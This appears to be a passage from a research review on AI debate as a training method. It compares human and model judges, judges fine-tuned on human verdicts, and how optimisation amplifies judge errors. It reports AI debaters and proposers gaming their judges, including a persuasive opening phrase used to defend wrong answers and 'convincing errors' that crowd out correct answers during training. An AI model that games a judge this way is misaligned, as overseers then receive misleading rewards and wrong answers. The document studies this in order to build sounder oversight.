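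One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the country funded exploratory research and then gave up, and the debater defending it had to argue that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A judge who knows about Concorde can reject that argument without help from the opposing debater.

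Participants first said whether they accepted a general claim about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half began with the wrong general belief. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read the debate and chose again.

The rise in human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% was measured among 92 people who each judged a debate alone. Before the debate, 38 of them were right, and afterwards 53 were. Nineteen switched to the correct statement and four switched away from it, a statistically significant improvement (*p* = 0.028). Most of the improvement came from people who had started with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among the 80 people in consultancies, the number who were right fell from 41 to 39, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than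 in debate.

This is good evidence that people changed their minds in the right direction, but weaker evidence that they became good judges. A score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, and chance could explain the difference between the final scores in debate and consultancy. Another 89 people read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic and were right 58.4% of the time, which was also too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

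The models started from a very different position from people. The table compares people with five commercial models that received no instructions about what to believe. Its last two columns are calculated from how often judges changed their answers.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
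| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

GPT-5.2 was the only model with a statistically significant change (*p* = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy declined, but not significantly (*p* = 0.068). Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

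Three small open models also became less accurate after reading debates. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, though either drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Much of Gemma's result comes from position bias. Gemma was right in 67.7% of debates when the correct side came first and in 27.3% when it came second. Averaged over both orders, Gemma did slightly worse than a judge that always picks the first speaker.

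### A gain from debate and a high final score

The title of Carro and colleagues' paper says that people correct their judgments through debate while weaker AI models do not. That fits Claude Sonnet 4 and the small models reasonably well, but not GPT-5.2, which corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than people did and almost never abandoned a right one. People gained more points largely because more of them started out wrong. These shares are rough, since the models had few errors to correct and judged each debate twice, once in each order.

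The title also describes only the change in score from before the debate to after it, which measures what the debate added to the judge's knowledge. The final score measures how often a verdict would reward the right debater, and every model in the table had a final score at least 21 points higher than the human participants'. On these questions, even Claude Sonnet 4 would supply more accurate rewards than the participants, and its rewards would be more accurate still if it didn't read the debates.

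The models' advantage came from facts they had probably seen in their original training data, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. Debate is meant for questions where the judge lacks that knowledge. If a judge starts near 50% accuracy, its final accuracy depends entirely on what it can learn from the debaters. The hidden stories come closer to that situation, and with them GPT-4-Turbo gained as much accuracy from debate as people did but still ended up less accurate.

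### Models told what to believe

Carro and colleagues tried to remove the head start by assigning each judge either the true or the false general belief about a topic. They did this through a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. This lowered the commercial models' average accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%.

Debate significantly raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed on average. For Claude Sonnet 4, two small changes partly offset each other, as judges with the true belief rose from 91.4% to 93.4% and those with the false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

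The prompt gave the judges two instructions that can conflict: respond authentically from the assigned perspective, and revise that perspective if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that repeats the false answer may be giving more weight to the first instruction rather than being stubborn. GPT-5.2's results make this explanation plausible. The model corrected 13 of its 30 errors when it had no assigned belief, but when it was assigned the false belief, its accuracy on the same questions fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after the debate.

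For the three small models, the researchers also tried persona capping, which changes the numbers a model computes internally so that it behaves more like a chosen character, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. Used alone, it led Llama to choose the intended false statement only 34% of the time and Qwen only 37%. It also made Gemma less accurate even when the researchers were trying to induce the true belief. Gemma's accuracy before the debate was then 61.5%, compared with 72.3% with no intervention.

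None of these methods reproduces the ignorance of a person who has never heard of exascale computing and has to learn about it from the debate. A model with an assigned belief may still have that information and be acting as though it doesn't, so its response to a debate is weak evidence of how it would judge a question it could not answer.

### Agreeing with people and being right

Researchers can also compare a fixed judge with people directly by checking whether they give the same verdicts. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Debatable Intelligence*, where language models and people scored the quality of debate speeches. Some models agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other.

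Agreement between model judges and people is useful for predicting how a human audience will rate a speech. It doesn't show that either group can tell which side is right, because a speech for a false claim can be clear, well organised and convincing.

In the COVID-19 debates, where each claim was either true or false, people and GPT-4o without a persona were each right about 70% of the time and gave the same verdict in 67.9% of debates. These figures imply that both were right in about 54% of debates, both were wrong in 14%, and only one was right in 32%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in only about 9%. Researchers who checked the model only against people's verdicts would notice the 32% of debates where they disagreed, but would count the shared errors as successes.

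## Judges trained on human verdicts

Researchers can train a judge model on human verdicts from a limited number of debates, then use it to supply the rewards for a whole training run. How good the rewards are depends on how well people judged, how well the model learned to predict their verdicts, and how closely the new debates resemble the ones people judged.

### From human verdicts to a reward

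Researchers start by collecting debates on questions whose answers the judges don't know. Michael and colleagues expected this to be hard on a large scale, partly because judges learn about a subject as they judge more debates about it. Researchers record each debate's transcript and the probability the judge gave each answer, then fine-tune a language model to predict the verdict from the transcript.

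Before using the model, researchers test its accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right) on debates held out from fine-tuning. These debates should cover new questions, because a model can do well on old ones by remembering the answers.

In debate training, a debater's reward is the probability that the judge model assigns to its answer. Calibration matters because an overconfident judge gives debaters little information to learn from. If the judge is 99% sure of nearly every verdict, a debater on the losing side gets about 0.01 whether its argument is good or poor.

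In 2023, Michael and colleagues proposed the fullest version of this procedure. They would collect hard questions from many fields, each with a known answer, a plausible wrong answer, and a complete justification too long to fit in a debate. Skilled judges from outside those fields would practise giving calibrated probabilities, with continuous feedback. They would judge debates between AI systems, human experts or both, and researchers would train a judge model on the results. The debaters would then learn by self-play against that model. To limit reward hacking and errors on unfamiliar debates, people would keep judging as the debaters improved and moved into new fields, and researchers would use their verdicts to correct the judge model.

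### What the judge should predict

Michael and colleagues left open whether the model should predict the probability a person gave, the correct answer, or a mixture of the two. Suppose a person gave answer A the probability *c*, and let *y* be 1 if A is correct and 0 if it isn't. The simplest mixture gives the model the target

$$t = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,c$$

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's probability *p* to reduce the loss −*t* log *p* − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals the target *t*. If the person gave A a 70% probability and B is correct, the target is 70% when λ is 0, 35% when λ is ½, and 0% when λ is 1.

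A model that cannot tell two debates apart has to give them the same probability, so it ends up near the average target for debates of that kind. That average is how confident people tend to be in A when λ is 0, and how often A is correct when λ is 1. A model that predicted people's confidence perfectly would therefore be overconfident wherever people are overconfident.

Using the correct answer as the target keeps people's mistakes out of the training data, but it only works for questions with an answer key, while people can also judge debates on questions without one. Michael and colleagues also saw a risk that the judge would learn to answer from memory. If it recognised a QuALITY story from its original training data, it could ignore the debaters, and its rewards would then be a poor measure of who argued better. They thought training on verdicts from people who had not read the story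 might help, but were unsure it would be enough.

### Debaters trained against a judge model

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) carried out much of this plan in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but without the continued human supervision. Their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was fairly accurate without fine-tuning but had two faults as a source of rewards. Its stated probabilities were overconfident, and it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though they argued for the correct answer only half of the time and had not yet been trained to persuade it.

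Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from Michael and colleagues and from Khan and colleagues, covering 851 debates and 760 consultancies. They estimated that about 10% of these verdicts favoured the wrong answer. For consultancies from Khan and colleagues, the model read only the first round of argument but had to predict the verdict a person gave after the third. Arnesen and colleagues justified this by saying that extra rounds had not made judges more accurate in the original study.

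After fine-tuning, the judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out debates and consultancies. The best-calibrated probabilities came from the tokens for the debaters' names, so the researchers used those instead of the number the model wrote.

The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches from the same two studies, some by people and some by GPT-4-Turbo. They then debated QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

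To compare speeches, the program had one debater write two openings and then two second speeches for each, which produced four complete debates. The reward for a second speech was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer, and the reward for an opening was the average confidence over the two debates that began with it. If one opening led to confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and the other to 0.7 and 0.5, the openings' rewards were 0.8 and 0.6.

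The debaters learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. Standard DPO uses only the information about which text was better. Arnesen and colleagues modified it to use the size of the difference as well:

$$\mathcal{L} = H(P, P_\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w)$$

$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big)$$

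$$P_\theta = \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

Here *y*₀ and *y*₁ are two speeches for the same side, *r* is the reward, *x* is the prompt, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. *P* is how strongly the model should prefer *y*₀, given the rewards. *P*_θ is how strongly it does prefer *y*₀, measured by how much training has changed the probability of each speech compared with the reference model π_ref. The cross-entropy *H* is smallest when the two match. The last term is a small supervised loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to write the better speech, *y_w*. (Arnesen and colleagues write it as απ_θ(*y_w*) but describe it as a supervised loss.)

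With their setting of γ = 7, rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give *P* = σ(1.4), or about 0.80, whereas the target in standard DPO would be 1. Rewards of 0.61 and 0.60 give about 0.52, so a difference that may be noise hardly changes the model. The researchers also tried the logarithm of the judge's confidence and its log-odds as rewards. Debaters trained with any of the three rewards beat those trained with standard DPO, and those trained on the plain confidence narrowly beat the other two groups.

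The judge model gave about 20,000 verdicts over two rounds of debater training, each of which used about 2,500 branching debates with four transcripts apiece. That is 12 verdicts for each transcript that a person had judged. Khan and colleagues' study alone had taken more than a thousand hours of annotators' time.

### What debate training changed

On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate speeches (*p* < 10⁻⁶). The researchers had rewarded the debaters only for winning, not for making the judge accurate. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but their training did not make the judge more accurate.

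Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. The accuracies below are averages over the stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in one transcript | 75% |
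| Debate | Two debaters who can answer each other | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. Rebuttals added little, and the judge was just as accurate when each side gave only one speech. This casts some doubt on the original argument for debate, which relies on one debater exposing the other's mistakes.

Having an opponent during training seemed to matter. With one speech per side, the judge reads the same kind of transcript in a debate as in a double consultancy, so the two differ only in how the speakers were trained. From halfway through training, every version of the debaters produced higher judge accuracy than every version of the consultants, and the differences were statistically significant except in comparisons with the final consultants. In the main experiment, training led debaters to quote 96% more words from the story, while consultants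 quoted less and repeated themselves. Arnesen and colleagues suggested that an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a speech with good evidence, so debaters gain less from making one.

No human judges evaluated the trained debaters. The researchers read some transcripts, but the only verdicts they reported came from the fine-tuned judge and from GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The two models largely agreed about which debaters were stronger, with a correlation of 0.98 between the win rates they produced. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that consultants had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

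The questions have known answers, so the 4-point gain is real for this judge even without human checks. But the judge was meant to predict human verdicts, and nobody tested whether it still did so on arguments selected to persuade it.

### Training the judge and debaters together

Ansh Radhakrishnan described an earlier experiment in a research update for Anthropic (2023), in which the judge kept learning along with the debaters. The judge was trained on correct answers rather than human verdicts, but the experiment shows what happens when a judge can adapt to its debaters.

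All the models started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. They used 1,586 QuALITY questions for training and 500 for testing. Earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to respond to their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other side's. The reward for arguing for answer A was the difference between the judge's scores for the tokens "A" and "B", which equals the log-odds of A:

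$$r_A = \ell_A - \ell_B = \log\frac{P(A)}{1 - P(A)}$$

This reward has no upper limit, unlike a probability. Raising the judge's confidence from 90% to 96% earns about as much as raising it from 50% to 75%, so a debater that is already winning still has a strong incentive to make the judge more certain.

| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Judge that sees only the question and answers |
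|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge that read the arguments improved by 4.6 points. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, did not improve on new questions, so the gain probably came from learning to evaluate arguments. The second judge was still right about 67% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the first judge's accuracy did not come from the debates.

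These figures average over debaters of different strengths. Within each version of the judge, Anthropic found no strong tendency for verdicts to be more accurate when the debaters were better. Arnesen and colleagues did find that tendency, using a fixed judge. The two gains are similar in size, but Anthropic's came from a better judge, while Arnesen and colleagues' came from better debaters.

Before Anthropic began training the judge in parallel, debaters had found a phrase that tended to persuade it. When defending a wrong answer, they would open by saying that the correct answer might look right at first but that a closer look favoured the other one. Radhakrishnan reported that the problem went away once the judge was being trained too. When the judge is trained with an answer key, every debate it gets wrong because of such a trick becomes a training example against the trick. A judge trained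 on human verdicts gets that correction only if people see the new debates and aren't fooled themselves.

Radhakrishnan also proposed a test of whether a judge's skill carries over to questions without an answer key. Researchers would train the judge and debaters on tasks with known answers, then stop updating the judge and train debaters on a new task. They would set aside the new task's answers and use them to check whether the judge was still right.

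Weaker judges may need fine-tuning to benefit from debate at all. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller, 2024) tested a judge much weaker than the debaters. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 was never more accurate after reading a debate than a judge that had not read one. The results weakly supported the idea that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could supervise the stronger model.

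### How human and model errors combine

A judge trained on human verdicts can be wrong because people were wrong or because it failed to predict them. Suppose people are right in 85% of debates and the model gives the same verdict as they do in 90%. With two possible answers, the model is right when it agrees with a correct person or disagrees with a mistaken one. If its disagreements are unrelated to people's errors, its accuracy is

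$$0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

The judge is therefore 7 points less accurate than the people it learned from. But its disagreements with people may well be related to people's errors, in which case the same 90% agreement can go with a quite different accuracy. The table shows the results for 100 debates, of which people judge 85 correctly.

| Where the model disagrees with people | Human errors it corrects | Correct verdicts it reverses | Model accuracy |
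|---|---|---|---|
| Only where people are wrong | 10 | 0 | 95% |
| Unrelated to whether people are right | 1.5 | 8.5 | 78% |
| Only where people are right | 0 | 10 | 75% |

Researchers cannot tell whether a trained judge is better or worse than human judges by measuring how often it agrees with them. To find out, researchers need some debates with known answers, even if they train the judge only on human verdicts.

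A model can be more accurate than the judges it learned from if their mistakes differ from person to person. When one judge in ten misses an argument because of tiredness, the other nine verdicts on similar debates outweigh the mistake, and the model learns the usual verdict. But when most judges make the same mistake, the model learns it too, and comparing its verdicts with theirs won't reveal the mistake.

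Human judges make both scattered mistakes and systematic ones. In Michael and colleagues' debates, many of the cases where a judge missed a clear argument were probably scattered lapses. But in 29% of wrong verdicts, the debater with the wrong answer had appealed to a false intuition the judge held, and in 13% the judge had relied on superficial features of the debaters' behavior. Other people might well share those intuitions and habits.

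The choice of human judges also matters. In the COVID-19 debates, debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for judges with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics. A model trained on one group's verdicts would probably learn to reward different arguments from a model trained on the other's. A model trained on both would probably learn something in between, unless its input specified which group's verdict to predict.

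Fine-tuning can still remove some of a model's own weaknesses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared six fine-tuned judges with the models they started from and found that most of the judges were more robust. These judges had learned from general preference data, not from debates. The researchers also found examples of human bias in that data, and they suspected that smaller judges are more likely to pick up accidental patterns in it.

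### Judges facing newer models

Researchers usually collect human verdicts before training begins. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that the model being trained then writes text that is less and less like the judge's training examples. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on consultancies by people and GPT-4-Turbo. When it first judged Llama-3-8B as a consultant, it sided with the consultant only 36% of the time, although the consultant had the correct answer in half of the cases. Weak arguments could explain this, or the judge could have been reacting to an unfamiliar style.

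Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured the effect directly, though not in debates. Their judges read a question and had to choose which of two responses from the same model was correct. The judges learned from answer keys, so human error played no part. The researchers sorted nine models into two groups. The weaker, mostly older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems in one attempt, and the stronger, mostly newer models solved 42% to 50%. The researchers then trained three different models as judges on responses from one group or the other, using three training methods for each.

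If Acc_new(*J*_old) is the accuracy on newer models' responses of a judge trained on older ones, two of their measures are

$$\text{FutureProof} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{new}}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

| Comparison on the mathematics problems | Difference in accuracy (points) |
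|---|---|
| Judges trained on older models: newer responses minus older responses (FutureProof) | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Newer responses: judges trained on newer models minus judges trained on older ones (RefreshAdvantage) | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Judges trained on newer models: older responses minus newer responses | −3.4 to +1.9 |
| New questions minus questions seen in training | −10.2 to +0.6 |

All nine judges trained on older models did worse on newer responses. That result alone could mean that stronger models make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot. The other comparisons suggest that the mismatch between training and test responses also matters. Training on newer responses helped in all nine cases, and eight of the nine judges trained that way did worse on older responses, even though those came from weaker models.

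New questions often reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training than on familiar ones, even when the responses to the familiar questions were new. Debate is meant for questions that nobody has answered yet, so a trained judge would constantly face unfamiliar questions. Tests that reuse training questions would overstate the judge's accuracy.

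Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use current AI systems to reward the next generation during training, so judges would routinely face models newer than themselves. The change in models is also more worrying in debate training than in Singh and colleagues' tests, because debaters change in whatever direction the judge's rewards encourage. None of the newer models in those tests had learned from the judge's rewards.

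Updating a judge recovered much of the lost accuracy. Singh and colleagues took three judges trained on older responses and trained them further on newer ones. Before the update, these judges were 4.3 to 7.0 points less accurate on the newer responses than judges trained only on those responses. Afterwards, one no longer trailed, and the other two trailed by 0.7 and 3.3 points. All the extra training data came with correct answers, which researchers can produce automatically for mathematics problems. To update a judge trained on human verdicts in the same way, they would need people to judge the new debates.

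## How training amplifies a judge's errors

A judge with fixed weights can still become less accurate during training, because the answers it reads change. Every wrong answer that the judge accepts earns a reward, so the proposer learns to write more answers like it. A kind of mistake that appears in one answer out of 50 at the start can end up in most answers.

### Why a small error grows

In the training objective given earlier, let *b* be the strength of the penalty (written β there), and let the reference model be the proposer as it was before training. For a single question, let π₀(*y*) be the starting probability of answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) its average reward. Training looks for the probabilities π(*y*) that maximise

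$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Once the probabilities are the best possible, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. The quantity *r*(*y*) − *b* log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) must then be the same for every answer, which gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), read this formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, so it applies to every kind of judge.

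Training therefore multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by *e*^(*d*/*b*), where *d* is the difference in their rewards. When *b* is small, even a slight preference by the judge changes this ratio greatly.

Suppose 60% of a proposer's answers are correct, and the judge accepts each with probability 0.90. Another 38% are plainly wrong, and the judge accepts those with probability 0.10. The last 2% are wrong but convincing, and the judge accepts them with probability 0.99. This judge starts out 88% accurate. The table shows the best policy for several values of *b*.

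| Penalty *b* | Answer accuracy | Convincing errors | Mean reward | Judge accuracy | Judge MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 2% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 76% | 3% | 0.73 | 88% | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 5% | 0.90 | 86% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 8% | 0.91 | 83% | −0.08 |
| 0.05 | 83% | 17% | 0.92 | 75% | −0.12 |
| 0.02 | 25% | 75% | 0.97 | 23% | −0.22 |

As the penalty weakens, training first removes the plain errors, and answer accuracy peaks at about 94% when *b* is near 0.17. After that, convincing errors replace correct answers. At *b* = 0.02, the ratio of convincing errors to correct answers has grown by a factor of *e*^4.5, or about 90, because the judge's acceptance rate is just 0.09 higher for the convincing errors. The mean reward keeps rising down the table, so someone who saw only the rewards would think training was going well.

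The MCC falls much earlier than answer accuracy. By *b* = 0.2 it is close to zero because the judge can't recognise most of the remaining errors, even though the answers are nearly as good as they ever get. A falling MCC is therefore a useful early warning, but it doesn't by itself show that the answers have become worse.

### What a critic has to change

If a critic exposes the flaw in the convincing errors, so that the judge accepts them with probability 0.50 instead of 0.99, practically every answer is correct at *b* = 0.02. Even if the critic lowered their acceptance rate only to 0.89, just below the rate for correct answers, answer accuracy would be 98%.

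If a critic lowers the judge's acceptance rate for every answer by the same amount, answer accuracy doesn't change. Subtracting 0.05 from all three rates multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, which cancels when *Z* rescales them, so accuracy at *b* = 0.02 is still 25%. Halving all three rates also preserves their ranking, but it halves the differences between them, which has the same effect as doubling *b*. Accuracy then rises to 76%, though further training with a weaker penalty would undo the gain.

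Kenton and colleagues argue that debate can work correctly even if the critic lies, because only the proposer's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. By the formula, false attacks are harmless if they work equally well against right and wrong answers, but do damage if they work better against right ones. A critic's win rate is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness, which depends on which answers it defeats.

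### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

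They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a program draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting and optimised models, the large model's scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

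The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast true quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, true quality peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the model has lost all the improvement it gained.

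Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so training against them could go further before true quality fell. The size of the model being trained mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected: a 6-billion-parameter model reached its peak true quality at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Strengthening the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve true quality at a given divergence, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. In the worked example, too, changing *b* only selects a row of the table, and choosing the best row requires an answer key.

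For quality to decline as it does in these curves, the judge's errors must get worse as answers become more unusual or, as in the worked example, favour a particular kind of wrong answer. Random error alone would not produce the decline. If a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same variance, each extra point of reward still brings half a point of true quality on average.

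More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved that, if the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve, the true gain Δ satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the divergence allowed, σ is the spread in true quality, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds about log(*pM*), further optimisation has no more information to use. The square root of log *M* fitted the peak gains in the experiments well, but log *M* fitted almost as well with the smallest reward models.

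Arnesen and colleagues had verdicts on 1,611 debates and consultancies. If each verdict counts as one comparison, this law predicts that ten times as many would raise the limit on true gain by only about 15%. The law assumes that researchers choose the comparisons in advance, so it does not cover a judge that keeps learning from the debaters' latest arguments.

DPO and related methods usually skip the separate reward model, but they have the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods.

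### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested in actual training whether a critic can prevent this decline. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the fixed judge. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. They used half the questions for training and half for validation. Only RLVR used the answer key for rewards. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation questions on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

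Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Answer accuracy rose and then declined. When the researchers included a critic and kept its visible text short, the reward rose less, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training method | Peak answer accuracy on validation questions |
|---|---|
| RLAIF (judge reads the solution alone) | 72.6% |
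| Debate (judge also reads a critique) | 74.7% |
| RLVR (answer key) | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so developers need a method that still gives good answers if they train past that point.

The 45% figure is uncertain because it comes from three RLAIF runs, four debate runs with different settings and a single RLVR run. It would be 37% if the RLVR run had peaked a point higher, or 57% if it had peaked a point lower. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than RLAIF's, but they acknowledge that they were overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same question as independent evidence.

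Debate's stability may be partly due to slower training. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of the baseline's, and used only about half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. Debate would therefore have taken longer to reach any given amount of hacking even if the critic had done nothing. The three RLAIF runs differed only in their random seeds, so they can't show how long a slower baseline would have stayed accurate. Slower training is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

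To test whether the debaters had stopped learning, the researchers matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in one training run. Later proposers did better against the same critic for about the first 40% of the run, and later critics did better against the same proposer for about the first 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and they did not cycle through strategies that beat each other in turn. Accuracy levelled off at around the same time and remained lower than with RLVR.

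### Why hacking spreads between questions

The worked example covers one question at a time, but a real proposer uses the same weights for every question. If a way of writing wins undeserved votes on one question, it may win them on thousands of others.

Kenton and colleagues found signs of this when they trained on only a fifth of their questions. RLVR's results on new questions got considerably worse, as one would expect if mathematical skill depends partly on practice with many kinds of problem. Rewards from the judge carried over to new questions much better. The researchers concluded that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve mathematics problems, perhaps because a judge model's exploitable errors vary little between questions. If so, a few hackable questions in a large training set could affect the proposer's behaviour on the whole set.

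Rewards were also strong enough to override instructions. In one experiment, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong final answers. Its accuracy started much lower than a normally prompted proposer's, but training raised it to a similar peak, both with and without a critic. In terms of the formula, correct answers started with a low probability, but their reward advantage was large enough to overcome it. Without a critic, the same proposer later learned to hack the judge.

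### What failed

Kenton and colleagues tried several other changes, and none beat the plain baseline.

- They showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The proposer hacked this judge faster than a judge that read one solution at a time.
- They made the proposer write short numbered steps that would be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the proposer spent effort on formatting that it would otherwise have spent on the mathematics.
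- In preliminary debate runs, they allowed draws or used a critic that did not learn. Both versions did about as well as the baseline or worse.

The worked example helps explain why paired solutions failed. Comparing two solutions gives the judge's preferences more weight without correcting them, and a judge that accepts convincing errors more readily than correct answers will probably also prefer a convincing error when the two are side by side.

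To see how much the critic could improve, the researchers also trained it with the answer key while keeping the proposer's model fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. So the critic could often tell which solutions were wrong but struggled to convince the judge, either because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or because the judge rarely changed its verdict. This may be one reason debate fell short of RLVR.

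### Selecting answers instead of training

Testing with best-of-*n* sampling takes less compute because it needs no training. In the worked example, suppose a program draws *n* answers and keeps the one the judge is most likely to accept. It picks a convincing error whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^*n*. Answer accuracy rises from 60% with one draw to 90% with four, then falls to 82% with ten and 67% with twenty.

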